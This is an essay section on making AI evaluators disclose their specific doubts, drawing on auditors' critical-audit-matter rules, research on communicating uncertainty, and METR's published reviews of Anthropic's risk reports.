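Financial auditors already have to publish something close to a doubt. In 2017 their US regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, introduced a rule requiring them to report *critical audit matters*. A matter qualifies if it relates to important figures in the accounts, required especially challenging, subjective or complex judgement, and was communicated, or had to be communicated, to the company's audit committee. The auditor must explain why each matter was difficult and how the audit dealt with it. The rule first applied to the largest companies in 2019.

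An auditor might explain, for example, that the value of a recently bought subsidiary depends heavily on a sales forecast. This doesn't mean the value is wrong, and the auditor must not imply that the matter changes the overall opinion on the accounts. A similar rule would require AI evaluators to identify their hardest judgements, such as whether a weak scaffold had lowered a score, even if they agreed with the company's conclusion.

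Studies of these rules have found modest effects. Britain introduced a similar requirement in 2013, and Gutierrez, Minutti-Meza and colleagues (2018) found no clear change there in investors' reactions, audit fees or audit quality. Lennox, Schmidt and Thompson later suggested that this was because companies had already disclosed most of the risks auditors described. In the United States, Burke and colleagues (2023) found that companies changed the notes in their accounts that auditors had linked to critical matters. Managers apparently explain a difficult estimate more fully when they know the auditor will draw attention to it.

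The British result may understate how much readers would learn from similar reports on AI. Investors could read about most of the risks elsewhere, whereas a buyer of an AI system usually has no other way to learn what evaluators thought of an unpublished test. But the American result suggests that the main benefit could come before publication, if a company improves a weak argument to avoid an awkward paragraph in its evaluators' report.

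In an experiment by Brasel and colleagues (2016), mock jurors were in some scenarios less likely to hold auditors liable for missing a fraud if the auditors had disclosed a related critical matter. This gives auditors a reason to be open about their doubts, but also to list every conceivable problem in case one ends up in court.

### Outside reviews of a developer's argument

An outside reviewer can judge whether a developer's evidence supports its conclusion without repeating every test. Anthropic has published several such reviews. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that the company's models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Anthropic released the report with a signed review by two of its own staff and another by METR. METR had access to an unredacted draft (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk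 Report*, 2025). Such access lets a reviewer judge whether a company has removed something that would change a reader's mind.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered a later sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6. METR wrote that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places.

METR (2026) was much more critical in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support it. On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. Its own tests reassured it, as did the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research.

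Many of METR's objections concerned a survey of Anthropic's staff about their use of the model. METR thought the survey had too few respondents and its questions were poorly framed and not detailed enough. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR had found in its own research how hard it is to get accurate answers to this kind of question. METR recommended a larger survey with more answer options, along with other evidence that could give earlier warning of progress.

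This kind of disclosure is the most useful to readers deciding how much weight to give a test. METR separated its opinion of the model from its opinion of the method and gave reasons for both. It also published its review of the original report alongside a review of the revised version that Anthropic planned to release, and advised readers to consult the original review. A company that corrects a report after criticism therefore can't hide the first version's weaknesses, unlike employers in New York, who could hide their old bias audits.

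The review came about three months after Anthropic released Opus 4.6, too late to affect the launch. Anthropic also took part voluntarily, and a developer with a weaker case could decline a review or pick a more lenient reviewer.

Rules on independence are still much weaker for AI evaluators than for financial auditors, whose work is inspected by a public oversight body. The EU's code of practice for AI allows exceptions to independent testing. In December 2025, a group of evaluators that includes METR published AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. The Gujarat results suggest that reviewers also need protection from losing work because of an unwelcome finding. A regulator could provide this by choosing the reviewer, setting the fee and preventing the developer from blocking any text except genuine secrets.

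### Does admitting doubt destroy trust?

Companies and regulators may fear that people will stop believing anything in a report that includes doubts. In 2020 van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments, with 5,780 participants in total, on how people react to uncertainty about facts. One took place on the BBC News website. Participants read about subjects such as unemployment and migration. Some saw only an estimate, some also saw a numerical range, and others read that the true figure could be higher or lower.

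People noticed the uncertainty, but it reduced their trust in the figures and the source only slightly. Verbal warnings caused most of that reduction, while a numerical range had little effect. An evaluator who can honestly give a range should therefore give one instead of vaguely saying that results "may vary".

This is good evidence against the broad claim that openness ruins trust. It is weaker evidence about the doubts that matter most in AI evaluation, which are about whether a test measures the right thing. A range around an unemployment figure doesn't raise that kind of doubt. Open disagreement may also do more damage than a margin of error. In a 2020 review of research on science communication, Gustafson and Rice found that disagreement among experts tended to have negative effects on audiences, while statistical uncertainty usually did not.

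Some loss of trust would be appropriate. If a test misses half of all dangerous models, a regulator who still trusts it as much as before has not understood the warning. People should trust good tests more than bad ones, but they can't if every report is written with the same confidence.

### When every report carries the same warning

A required caveat can become standard wording that readers skip. Lawyers may prefer a sentence they have already approved, and evaluators can use it to satisfy the rule without offending a client. The caveat "benchmarks may not reflect real-world performance" applies to almost every benchmark, so it doesn't help anyone choose between them.

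Suppose 30 of 100 tests are poor. If all 100 reports carry the same warning, a reader still knows only that each test has a 30% chance of being poor. Suppose instead that evaluators write a specific objection in 18 of the 30 reports on poor tests and in 7 of the 70 reports on sound ones. A test with an objection then has a 72% chance of being poor (18 of 25), and a test without one has a 16% chance (12 of 75).

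A good rule would require details that are hard to copy from one report to another. Evaluators might have to name the conclusion they doubt, say whether the test is more likely to overstate or understate the danger, and describe the evidence that would resolve the doubt. They should also be free to write that they have no serious doubt. If they had to find one every time, reports on sound tests would soon contain as many objections as reports on poor ones.

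Outside reviewers could check whether the caveats still meant anything. They could compare them with the previous year's and ask evaluators in confidence whether the published report included their main doubt. So that people in small teams couldn't be identified, the reviewers would publish only the combined answers from several companies. If most evaluators said their main doubt was missing, the regulator would know that the caveats had become a formality.
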